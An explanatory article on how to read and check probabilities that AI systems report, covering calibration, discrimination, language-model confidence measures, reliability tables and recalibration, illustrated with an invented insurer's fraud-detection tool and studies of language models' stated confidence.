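# How to read the probabilities that AI systems report

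## What an AI system's probability says and what it leaves out

Many AI systems attach a probability to what they produce. Lenders use software that estimates the chance that an applicant will default, weather services publish a chance of rain, and a chatbot will give a probability that its answer is correct if a user asks. These numbers all lie between 0 and 100%, but they don't show how the system arrived at them or what a reader should do with them.

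The running example is an invented car insurer that receives 10,000 claims a year. Its investigators find that about 200 of them, or 2%, are fraudulent. A software tool reads each incoming claim, and beside one for a stolen car it displays "90% likely fraudulent". The claims handler can pay, ask for documents, send the file to an investigator or refuse. Real insurers have similar tools. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, 88% of the 193 car insurers that answered a survey published in 2022 used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. Insurers named fraud detection among the uses.

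### Where the number comes from

Most tools of this kind compute the number from past cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, divides the work into two steps. Someone chooses a simplified description of the case, and a model then turns that description into a number. The insurer's description might consist of the sum claimed, the days between the theft and the report, and the customer's earlier claims. The model is built from old claims that investigators have sorted into fraudulent and honest. An output of 90% means, in effect, that nine in ten of the old claims with this sort of description turned out to be fraudulent. The tool has not found a forged receipt or detected a lie. If the 90% is accurate, about ten of every 100 claims that receive it come from honest customers, and the handler cannot tell from the number which ten they are.

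Readers can easily forget the group behind a probability when it is attached to a named person. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. The statistician Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, traces the figure to what is probably its source, a genetic testing company's website, which gave "up to 87%" by age 70 as the risk for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That figure is for carriers in general, and Dawid reaches no firm answer on whether it was also Jolie's own risk, though he accepts that the frequency among people like her was useful for her to know.

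A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce a number by writing one, just as it writes the rest of its answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes this stated confidence from a score that engineers compute from the likelihoods the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. In the research it reviews, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the computed score did. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. This is overconfidence, which means that stated probabilities are higher, on average, than the share of correct outputs. On the plain version of the same test, the confidence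 stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its actual accuracy. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found a far wider gap when a version of the same OpenAI model worked on open mathematical conjectures. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and its actual success rate was 10.3%.

If the insurer's tool were a language model, its "90%" might not be based on any count of past claims. The insurer could still check it the same way as a computed number, by looking at how many of the claims that received 90% proved fraudulent.

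### The basic terms

The *base rate* is how common an event is in the group the case comes from; at the insurer, 2% of claims are fraudulent. The *reference class* is the group of cases a probability averages over, which could be all 10,000 of the insurer's claims or only the thefts that customers reported more than a week late. *Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match results. If the tool is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 claims it puts at 90% are fraudulent, and about 20 of every 100 it puts at 20%. *Discrimination*, which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment, is how well a score separates one kind of case from the other, however high or low the scores are overall. The tool discriminates well if fraudulent claims nearly always get higher numbers than honest ones. The *threshold* is the probability above which a person or system acts; the insurer might send every claim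 above 30% to an investigator.

A calibrated number can be useless. Suppose the insurer replaces its tool with a single line of code that gives every claim 2%. Over a year the forecasts add up to 200 frauds (10,000 × 0.02), and investigators find 200. The tool is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help handlers tell a forged invoice from an honest one, because both receive the same number. Dawid's example is a weather forecaster who always announces 50% in a place where it rains every other day. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a predictor that ignores all the evidence about a case and reports the overall average, or base rate, meets the definition of calibration, as does one that uses the evidence perfectly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that on all the measures of miscalibration known until then,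 a forecaster who always gives the base rate scores as well as or better than a truthful, informed one.

Inaccurate probabilities can still be useful if they separate the riskier claims from the safer ones. Imagine a tool that gives 90% to 300 claims, of which 150 prove fraudulent, and 10% to the other 9,700, of which 50 do. Both figures are much too high, since the true shares are 50% and about 0.5%, and a handler who believed them would expect 1,240 frauds a year instead of 200. But an investigator who opens only the 300 files at 90%, or 3% of the year's claims, will find three quarters of the fraud. Anyone who knows the tool's record can also correct its figures, by reading "90%" as 50% and "10%" as about 0.5%. No such correction can improve the line of code that gives every claim 2%, because it uses no information about the individual claim.

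A system that is often right does not necessarily report its confidence well. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Four questions the number leaves open

A claims handler who reads "90% likely fraudulent" still has to find out elsewhere which event the 90% concerns, how accurate the tool has been so far, which group of claims the figure describes, and what to do about it.

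The word "fraudulent" does not pin down the event. It could cover a forged document, an inflated repair bill, a refusal that the customer never contested or a court's finding, and the number of past "frauds" depends on which of these the insurer entered in its records. Even a weather forecast leaves this kind of room. Cen, Siderius and colleagues, in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, list five readings of "a 20 percent chance of rain" in Boston:

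- rain for about a fifth of the day
- rain on 20 of 100 days with the same weather conditions
- two meteorologists in ten predicting rain
- certain rain, but over only a fifth of the area
- certain rain, with the 20 percent describing how heavy it will be

In practice, people interpret probabilities differently. Dawid recounts a street survey in five cities in which several people in New York and Berlin took a 30% chance of rain to mean that three in ten meteorologists believed it would rain. The standard meaning is that it rains in three out of ten cases when the weather conditions are like today's. Cen and colleagues add that designers of AI risk scores are often no surer what the scores mean than their users are.

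A score between 0 and 1 does not count as a probability until someone has compared it with results. The university course text *Decisions* (2024) makes this comparison for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes. Cases with scores between 0.5 and 0.75 belonged to the class in question roughly 75 to 90% of the time. The insurer therefore needs to know how earlier claims with a score of 90% turned out. Developers often don't report how well scores match results, which is called calibration. A review cited in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) found that discrimination, or how well a model separates the classes, was reported for 63% of prediction models, and calibration for only 36%.

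Choosing the group is harder, because a claim belongs to many groups at once. Say the owner of the stolen car reported the theft nine days late and has been a customer for twelve years. Suppose that 15% of late theft reports prove fraudulent, but only 1% of claims from such long-standing customers do. Both frequencies are correct and apply to this claim, and counting alone cannot settle which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows that calibration does not solve it. A tool's probabilities can match results over all claims and still be wrong within some group of them. Only a tool that never errs could be calibrated within every group, because any cases it gets wrong could be gathered into a group of their own. Two calibrated predictors can therefore differ about the same case. *Calibration through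 the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that one might give a 60% chance of rain where another gives 30%.

A handler who has settled all this still has only a probability, and the right action also depends on the stakes. *Decisions* gives the example of a doctor choosing among three treatments for a patient who may have a disease. With the mild treatment, the patient loses four years of life if the disease is present and none if it is absent. With the intensive one, the patient loses four years if the disease is absent and none if it is present. With the intermediate one, the patient loses one year either way. The mild treatment is best when the probability of disease is below 25%, the intensive one when it is above 75%, and the intermediate one in between. A doctor who knew only that the disease was probably present could not choose between the intermediate and intensive treatments.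 The insurer is in a similar position, with four possible actions and only two possible facts about the claim. Simeone treats leaving a decision to someone else as another action, with its own loss.

Höltgen proves that calibrated probabilities let a decision maker predict the total gains and losses from a policy, provided they are calibrated among cases with equal stakes. If a tool gives 100 insurance claims a 90% probability of fraud and 90 prove fraudulent, it is calibrated over the hundred. Say half the claims are for €1,000 and half for €20,000, and the insurer refuses them all. It would expect five of the ten honest claims to be small and five large, so that honest customers lose €105,000 in total. If all ten happen to be large, those customers lose €200,000, and the insurer could not have foreseen this from the tool's overall record.

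### Three senses of "humans must interpret"

People who write about AI tools often insist that humans must interpret the output. This can mean three different things, and the later sections test each one.

The probability does not contain the answers to the four questions, so someone has to supply them, though not necessarily the claims handler. Cen and colleagues propose that makers deliver each tool with a specification of its inputs, its outputs and what they mean, along with a description of the data behind it. The makers would then answer in advance some of the questions a handler now has to guess at.

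A handler may know that a particular garage has been issuing false invoices, which the tool's data do not cover. The same handler may also, out of habit, refuse every claim the tool scores above 50%. Only experiments and records can show how often human judgment improves on the number alone, and the answer could differ between insurance fraud and medicine.

The moral and legal claim that a person or company ought to answer for the result does not depend on anyone's skill with probabilities. An insurer can owe redress to a customer it wrongly refused even if a second computer would have read the number better than the handler did. US regulators take this position. Existing state insurance laws apply whether a human, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026).

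The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the published text of the clause on human oversight, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that enables overseers "to correctly interpret" the output and to disregard it. The clause would probably not apply to the invented insurer. In its worked examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classes software that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits as high-risk, but places health insurers' claims-management tools outside the high-risk category for insurance. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. European insurers face expectations from their own supervisor in any case. EIOPA (2025), the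 EU's insurance and pensions authority, includes explainability and human oversight in its opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI.

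## Finding out what the number measures

A reader can start to work out what an AI system's number means by filling in the phrase "the probability that (event), among (cases), as measured by (method)". The event is what will turn out true or false, the cases are the reference class, and the method is the procedure that produced the number. For the stolen car, the claims handler might write "the probability that an investigator would record the claim as fraudulent, among claims of similar size, delay and customer history that the insurer closed between 2021 and 2025, as measured by a model fitted to those claims".

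Each part limits what the 90% can be used for. A figure for what investigators record is little help in predicting whether the insurer would win a lawsuit. Claims closed by 2025 may include few examples of a trick that became popular in 2026. If neither the insurer nor the software company can fill in one of the blanks, the handler can use the score only to sort files. The method is often the hardest part to find out, because very different procedures produce numbers that look alike.

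### Class probabilities

Many classifiers, including most neural networks, first compute a raw score for each class. Raw scores can be of any size, and even negative. A formula called softmax then turns them into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

share of a class = e^(raw score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

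Suppose the insurer's tool has three classes, one of them for claims that lack the papers needed to decide.

| Class | Raw score | e^(raw score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.90 |
| Honest | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| Incomplete | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 60.7 | 1.00 |

The handler sees 0.90, but the formula that produces it doesn't take into account how many such claims proved fraudulent. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 3 and 1 would keep the classes in the same order but raise the displayed figure to 99%, and halving the original scores would lower it to 68%. Training adjusts the raw scores so that the shares fit the old claims, but only comparing the shares with actual outcomes can show how well they fit new claims. The shares also add up to 1 whatever the tool receives, so a tool trained only on car claims will still divide a claim for a stolen boat among the same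 three classes.

Other classifiers compute their number differently, and *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives a class probability directly. A random forest, made up of many decision trees, can report the proportion of trees that vote for a class. If 90 of 100 trees vote for fraud, the 90% is the share of trees that agree, and they can make the same mistake because they all learned from the same old claims.

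In their own experiment, Behzad and colleagues used a random forest to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. It was right 80% of the time overall. Some participants saw the forest's confidence in each prediction. Others saw "AI's accuracy for similar individuals", which the researchers calculated by grouping people according to where the forest tended to err and counting its correct predictions in each group. Three numbers could therefore apply to a single prediction (the overall accuracy, the forest's confidence and the accuracy for similar people). All three concerned whether the prediction was right, but they covered different cases and were calculated differently.

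### Similarity scores

A face-matching program compares two photographs by converting each into a long list of numbers and calculating how alike the lists are. Photographs of the same person tend to get similar lists. A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the calculation multiplies the corresponding entries and adds the products (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24), then divides by the product of the lists' magnitudes (5 × 5 = 25), giving 0.96.

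A score of 0.96 from a program that compares faces measures how close two photographs are, not the chance that they show the same person. One program may typically give two strangers 0.2 and another may give them 0.7, so a score of 0.7 can be strong evidence of a match from the first program and no evidence from the second. To get a probability, someone has to collect pairs of photographs of known people and count how many of the pairs that scored about 0.96 show one person. An insurer that compares pictures of damage with those in earlier claims, to catch customers who reuse them, would have to do the same with pairs of damage pictures.

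### Numbers from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into the probability that each token comes next. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, and they are evidence of truth only to the extent that true statements are also likely continuations.

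*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the usual way to get a number for a whole answer, which is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets about 0.65. Longer answers get lower numbers even if they are just as true, so some researchers take the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.65, or about 0.87.

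An answer's token score depends heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models to four sets of questions and changed only the text that preceded each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The answers were equally correct in both cases. Most of the effect on how token scores compared with stated confidence came from the wording of the instruction, so a full description of the method has to include the prompt.

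Engineers can also make the next token bear on truth by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading off the probability of the token "True". Researchers call the result P(True), but they use the name for several procedures. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) computes it both from the token's probability and from the share of "True" among repeated replies. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had no access to token probabilities, so they asked the model to write down the probability.

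A model always gives its stated confidence in writing. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which contains the question and the model's answer, with instructions to give a number from 0 to 100. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild object that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. All three are affiliated with a company, and they argue for a different type of model, trained on numerical records.

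Some evidence supports their objection. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used the internal activity of three small open models to estimate how often a model would answer a given question correctly. The pattern of activity associated with high stated confidence was almost unrelated to that estimate. Stated confidence also depends on wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked two newer models about the same fixed answers in equivalent words, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Stated confidence can still be informative, and in Meyer and colleagues' study it separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did.

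Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match, so it measures how likely the model is to give the same answer again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which graduate students put each question to a model 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed in 77% of the cases. In 48% of those cases, the majority answer was wrong. Newer models also repeat their errors. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three further ones, and all three supported four of the nine wrong answers from DeepSeek Flash and two of the eight from Claude Sonnet 5. The lowest possible agreement depends on the answer format. With four options, the most common answer must have at least a quarter of the votes, but when the answer can be any whole number up to 999, its share can be close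 to zero.

A second model can also check the first one's answer, in which case the number measures how likely the second model is to approve it. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical statements by DeepSeek Flash with Wikipedia. It marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers checked those 20 by hand and had to change 15 of the labels. A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. Ding found that smaller Claude models and GPT models picked the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

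### One question, four numbers

Suppose the claims handler asks a chatbot how many days the insurer's standard policy gives a customer to report a stolen car. The chatbot has no access to the policy and answers "14 days". The insurer's engineers then measure its confidence in four ways. The figures are invented.

| Method | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of the first token | 55% | The chance that the reply begins with "14" |
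| Ask the model how sure it is | 95% | Nothing directly: the model writes "95" |
| Show it the answer and ask "True or false?" | 72% | The chance that the next token is "True" |
| Ask the question 20 more times | 85% | The share of replies that also give two weeks (17 of 20) |

The 55% is low because it covers only one wording of the answer. If the model also gives a 20% probability to "Fourteen" and 10% to "Two weeks", the three wordings total 85%, which matches the share of repeated replies. The true-or-false prompt gives the model a different choice, and a general tendency to say "True" can raise the figure. The 95% reflects, among other things, the numbers people tend to write when asked how sure they are.

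Now suppose the insurer shortened the period to ten days last spring. The answer is wrong, but all four numbers are above 50% because the model learned from older documents. The handler wants the probability that the current policy says 14 days, which none of the four methods measures. The handler can check by opening the policy.

### How people read "85% confident"

Chatbot users rarely know which method produced a confidence figure. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study how users interpret these figures. All the participants were in the United States and already used AI.

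The eight interviewees were between 16 and 29 years old. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a chat about a medicine's side effects, in which the answers carried marks such as "high confidence" or "85%". The interviewees took such figures to mean four different things:

- the chance that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how far the answer agrees with its sources
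- that the system has already checked the answer

These readings have different consequences. If an answer has 20 sentences, the first reading implies that about 15 of every 100 such answers are wrong, while the second implies that three sentences in this answer are wrong. A reader who takes the third reading learns little if the source is unreliable, and a reader who thinks the system has already checked the answer may not check it. Several interviewees switched between readings during a conversation. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, though some complained that they could not tell from a percentage how anyone had arrived at it.

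The survey covered 1,000 adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 79% considered it important to know when the chatbot was not confident about a health question, and 77% said the same about legal questions. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for further information online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

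In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. One group saw the answer alone. The other groups also saw one of five displays:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
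- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

Participants then rated the chatbot on five-point scales. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 for accuracy, and answers shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. The gap in accuracy ratings between right and wrong answers was just as small. Initial trust was highest with the plain label, followed by the source icons, and lowest with the percentage, which most interviewees had preferred. The source icons with a sentence got the highest ratings for giving participants enough information to judge the answer. All these differences were small, and many displays did no better than having no display.

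The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the differences between displays disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. On average, trust fell more among people who had seen a high rating (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low one (0.41 points).

The experiment showed high and low ratings with both right and wrong answers, so it measured how displays change people's impressions, not whether an accurate figure helps them. Participants also had no decision to make, so they may have had little reason to pay attention to the display.

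### Words in place of numbers

A system can also express its confidence in words, which vary even more in meaning. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers in *Tidy Tuesday*, and about eight in ten people put "likely" between 60% and 85%. The range for "realistic possibility" was 25% to 80%, although the phrase officially means 40 to 50% in the UK. Most participants were native English speakers, so the general public may well disagree more. If the insurer's tool reported "likely fraudulent" instead of "90%", most readers would think of a lower figure.

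What people mean by "likely" also depends on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one answer was as low as 8 slopes in 100, possibly because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high. Similarly, a fraud investigator who knows that only 2% of claims are fraudulent might call a claim with a 20% chance "likely fraud".

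*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand words for probability. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. On European drug labels, "rare" means a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, so even the lowest average is 70 times the official maximum.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn eleven expressions of probability into numbers and compared the results with a benchmark from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave higher figures. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. Most of the models were also fairly consistent when turning a number into a word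 and back. So when a chatbot writes "possible" for a 50% chance, its reader will, on average, think the chance is about 37%.

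## Checking the number against results

A claims handler who knows how a tool arrives at "90% likely fraudulent" still needs to know how accurate its past probabilities have been. The insurer can find out by comparing them with what its investigators later established. The same method works for a chatbot's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that it requires only two facts about each case, the probability and whether the output was right.

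### Building a reliability table

The insurer starts with closed claims that played no part in building the tool, because a model usually fits the cases it learned from better than new ones. For each claim, it records the probability the tool displayed and the final outcome. It then groups the claims by probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and makes a reliability table showing each group's number of claims, average stated probability and share that proved fraudulent. If the tool is calibrated, the average stated probability and the share of fraud roughly agree in every row.

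The outcomes need as much care as the probabilities. If investigators open only the files with high scores, the insurer misses any fraud among the rest and counts those claims as honest. It can avoid this by also investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims. Investigators should work without seeing the score, since it might bias them. Mistakes in judging outcomes can also distort the results considerably. In the test of document questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an automatic grader rejected some correct answers because the model had written a date or an amount in an unexpected form. Such errors make a system look more overconfident than it is.

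The share in each row is only an estimate, because another year's claims would have given a slightly different one. Wilson's 95% interval is a common way to show how far off it might be. If r is the observed share, n the number of cases and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The invented tool gave 90% to 300 claims, of which 150 proved fraudulent. The observed share is 50%, and the interval runs from 44% to 56%. If the insurer had only ten such claims and five were fraudulent, the interval would run from 24% to 76%. Ten claims would be enough to show that 90% is too high, but too few to determine what figure should replace it.

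### Four measures and what they hide

Researchers often reduce a reliability table to a single figure. The simplest is the calibration gap:

gap = average stated probability − share of cases that came true

A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a system that reports probabilities 20 points too high on hard questions and 20 points too low on easy ones can have a gap of zero.

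The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of this cancelling by taking the size of the gap in each group, ignoring its direction, and averaging:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in the group ÷ all cases) × |average stated probability − share that came true|

The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each probability p with its outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

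Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

The table below applies the four measures to three tools from the opening section: the one with inflated numbers, the same tool corrected to match the results, and the line of code that gives every claim 2%.

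| Tool | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 300 claims, 10% for the rest | +0.104 | 0.104 | 0.026 | 0.87 |
| The same tool, corrected to 50% and 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.87 |
| 2% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

The ECE is zero for both the corrected tool and the code that ignores the claims, so it cannot show that only the tool finds fraud. It also weights each group by its size, which can hide serious errors in small groups. The uncorrected tool's worst error is overstating its "90%" claims by 40 points, and those are the claims handlers are most likely to act on. Only 3% of claims are in that group, so the error adds just 0.012 to the ECE. Most of the total comes from the 9,700 claims at 10%.

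The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the lines between groups. Suppose a tool gives 100 claims a 62% probability of fraud, and 52 of them are fraudulent. It gives another 100 claims a probability of 68%, and 78 of those are fraudulent. In a single group from 60 to 70%, the average stated probability and the share of fraud are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the group at 65% gives a gap of ten points in each new group and an ECE of 0.10. Very narrow groups inflate the ECE, because each contains so few cases that chance alone produces gaps.

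The Brier score rewards accurate probabilities. If the true chance of an event is q and a system states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The right-hand side is smallest when p equals q, so a system does best by reporting the true chance. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty about the case itself, which no choice of p can remove. This term is tiny for a rare event, so almost any Brier score looks good. For example, a score of 0.026 is worse than the 0.020 achieved by the code that gives every claim 2%, though both are close to the perfect score of zero. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so the original tool scores worse for its inflated probabilities even though it finds most of the fraud. A Brier score therefore means little without the score for always giving the base rate as a comparison.

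Correcting the numbers leaves the AUROC at 0.87, because it depends only on their order. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a tool can compare similar cases. If stolen-car claims are much more often fraudulent than windscreen claims, a tool that only tells the two types apart will have a good AUROC but won't help compare two stolen-car claims. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found something similar when they estimated two language models' chances of being right from the models' internal activity. The estimate was good at separating questions the models could answer from questions they could not, but its AUROC was only about 0.65 among several answers to the same question.

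### A test on open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues published their whole procedure in enough detail to follow. On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. It chose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, half of them little known and half moderately well known, and assigned a probability to each. It worked on them until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself that did research or reviewed it. Proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, confirm the solutions.

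The researchers left 13 problems out of their main analysis. Eight already had solutions before the model gave its probabilities, and five had no clear and faithful wording. For two of those five, the model had found answers that exploited a condition missing from the researchers' wording. Over the 92 problems still open in August, the AUROC is 0.72 if those two answers count as failures and 0.66 if they count as successes.

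This reliability table covers the 87 remaining problems. Khaitan and colleagues report the interval for the whole set, and the interval for each row comes from the same Wilson formula.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 1–16% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 1–25% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 6–41% |
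| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 14–69% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 0–79% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% | 6–19% |

The numbers are too high to be read as probabilities. In every row, the average stated probability is above even the top end of the interval. The 87 probabilities add up to about 54 expected solutions, but the model found nine. The Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that saying 50% for every problem would have scored. Saying 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093, though nobody could have known that figure in advance. The ECE is 0.513, the same as the calibration gap, because the stated probabilities are too high in every row and no errors cancel.

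The probabilities were more useful for ranking the problems. The AUROC of 0.714 means that when each of the nine solved problems is paired with each of the 78 unsolved ones, the solved problem had the higher probability in about 71% of the 702 pairs, counting ties as half. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a probability of at least 75% (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have got four solutions by taking the highest-rated ones, and could have expected fewer than two by picking at random.

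With only nine solutions, this advantage could partly be luck. Five of the nine came from two groups of closely related problems, so they are not five independent successes. When the researchers allowed for such groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC over the 92 open problems ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for a useless score. They also don't show that the model put equal effort into every problem. Putting more effort into the problems it rated highly could account for some of the pattern.

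The model repeatedly erred by finding a step that simplified a problem and treating it as almost a proof. The only problem it gave a probability of 90% or more reduced to a set of inequalities that it then failed to prove.

When this model gives "80%" for a conjecture of this kind, the record suggests that the actual chance is about one in three, with an interval from one in seven to two in three. That is still higher than the chance for a problem the model rates at 55%. These results don't carry over to an "80%" from the same model about a date or a drug dose. The study also can't show what "20%" would mean, because the model listed only problems it rated at 50% or more.

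### Correcting the numbers

Recalibration means replacing each stated probability with one that fits the system's record, as the insurer did when it changed "90%" to 50%.

One widely used method is temperature scaling, which Xi and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper on neural networks by Guo and colleagues. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax turns them into shares. A temperature of 2 halves the raw scores, the same change that lowered the three-class tool's figure for fraud from 90% to 68%. Engineers try different temperatures and keep the one that best fits a set of known outcomes.

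Another method, isotonic regression, takes a record like the table of conjectures and finds the corrected numbers that best fit it without ever going down as the stated numbers go up. In that table, the share solved rises with each row until the last, where it drops to zero, so the method merges the last two rows, which together contain nine problems, three of them solved. A stated probability in the 50s or 60s becomes about 5%, one in the 70s becomes 18%, and anything from 80% up becomes 33%.

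These corrected numbers fit the 87 problems perfectly, row by row, because they were calculated from those problems. Testing whether they work requires held-out cases, which are cases that weren't used to make the correction. Because the corrected numbers are based on only nine solutions, they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Testing on held-out cases of the same kind can make a correction look more reliable than it is on other questions. Xi and colleagues used isotonic regression on a set of trivia questions to correct the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. On held-out questions from that set, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, which is close to perfect. When they applied the same correction to three other sets of factual questions, the ECE fell only from 0.542 to 0.274, so the corrected confidence still differed from actual accuracy by about 27 points on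 average.

The model had answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly but only 26% of the others. The correction was based on how often a stated "90" was right on questions that the model usually answered correctly, and a "90" was right much less often on the harder ones. The AUROC stayed at about 0.71 because rescaling cannot improve the order of the numbers. The insurer would have the same problem if it corrected its tool on car claims and then used it for boats, or if criminals found a new trick. Even a change in how common fraud is would make the correction inaccurate, as the next section discusses.

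Xi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activity just before it answers, how likely the answer is to be right. They then retrained the model to state that estimate. The best version had an ECE of about 0.10 on the three other question sets, compared with 0.27 for the rescaled numbers. But when the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the retrained version was still confident.

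### How language models have scored

Researchers have now checked many language models in this way, mostly on questions with known answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions required picturing a physical situation, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had answers that were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

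Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Within each generation, a company's larger model did better than its smaller one. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On questions whose answers were almost impossible to know, strong models tended to state 25% even though they guessed right more often than that.

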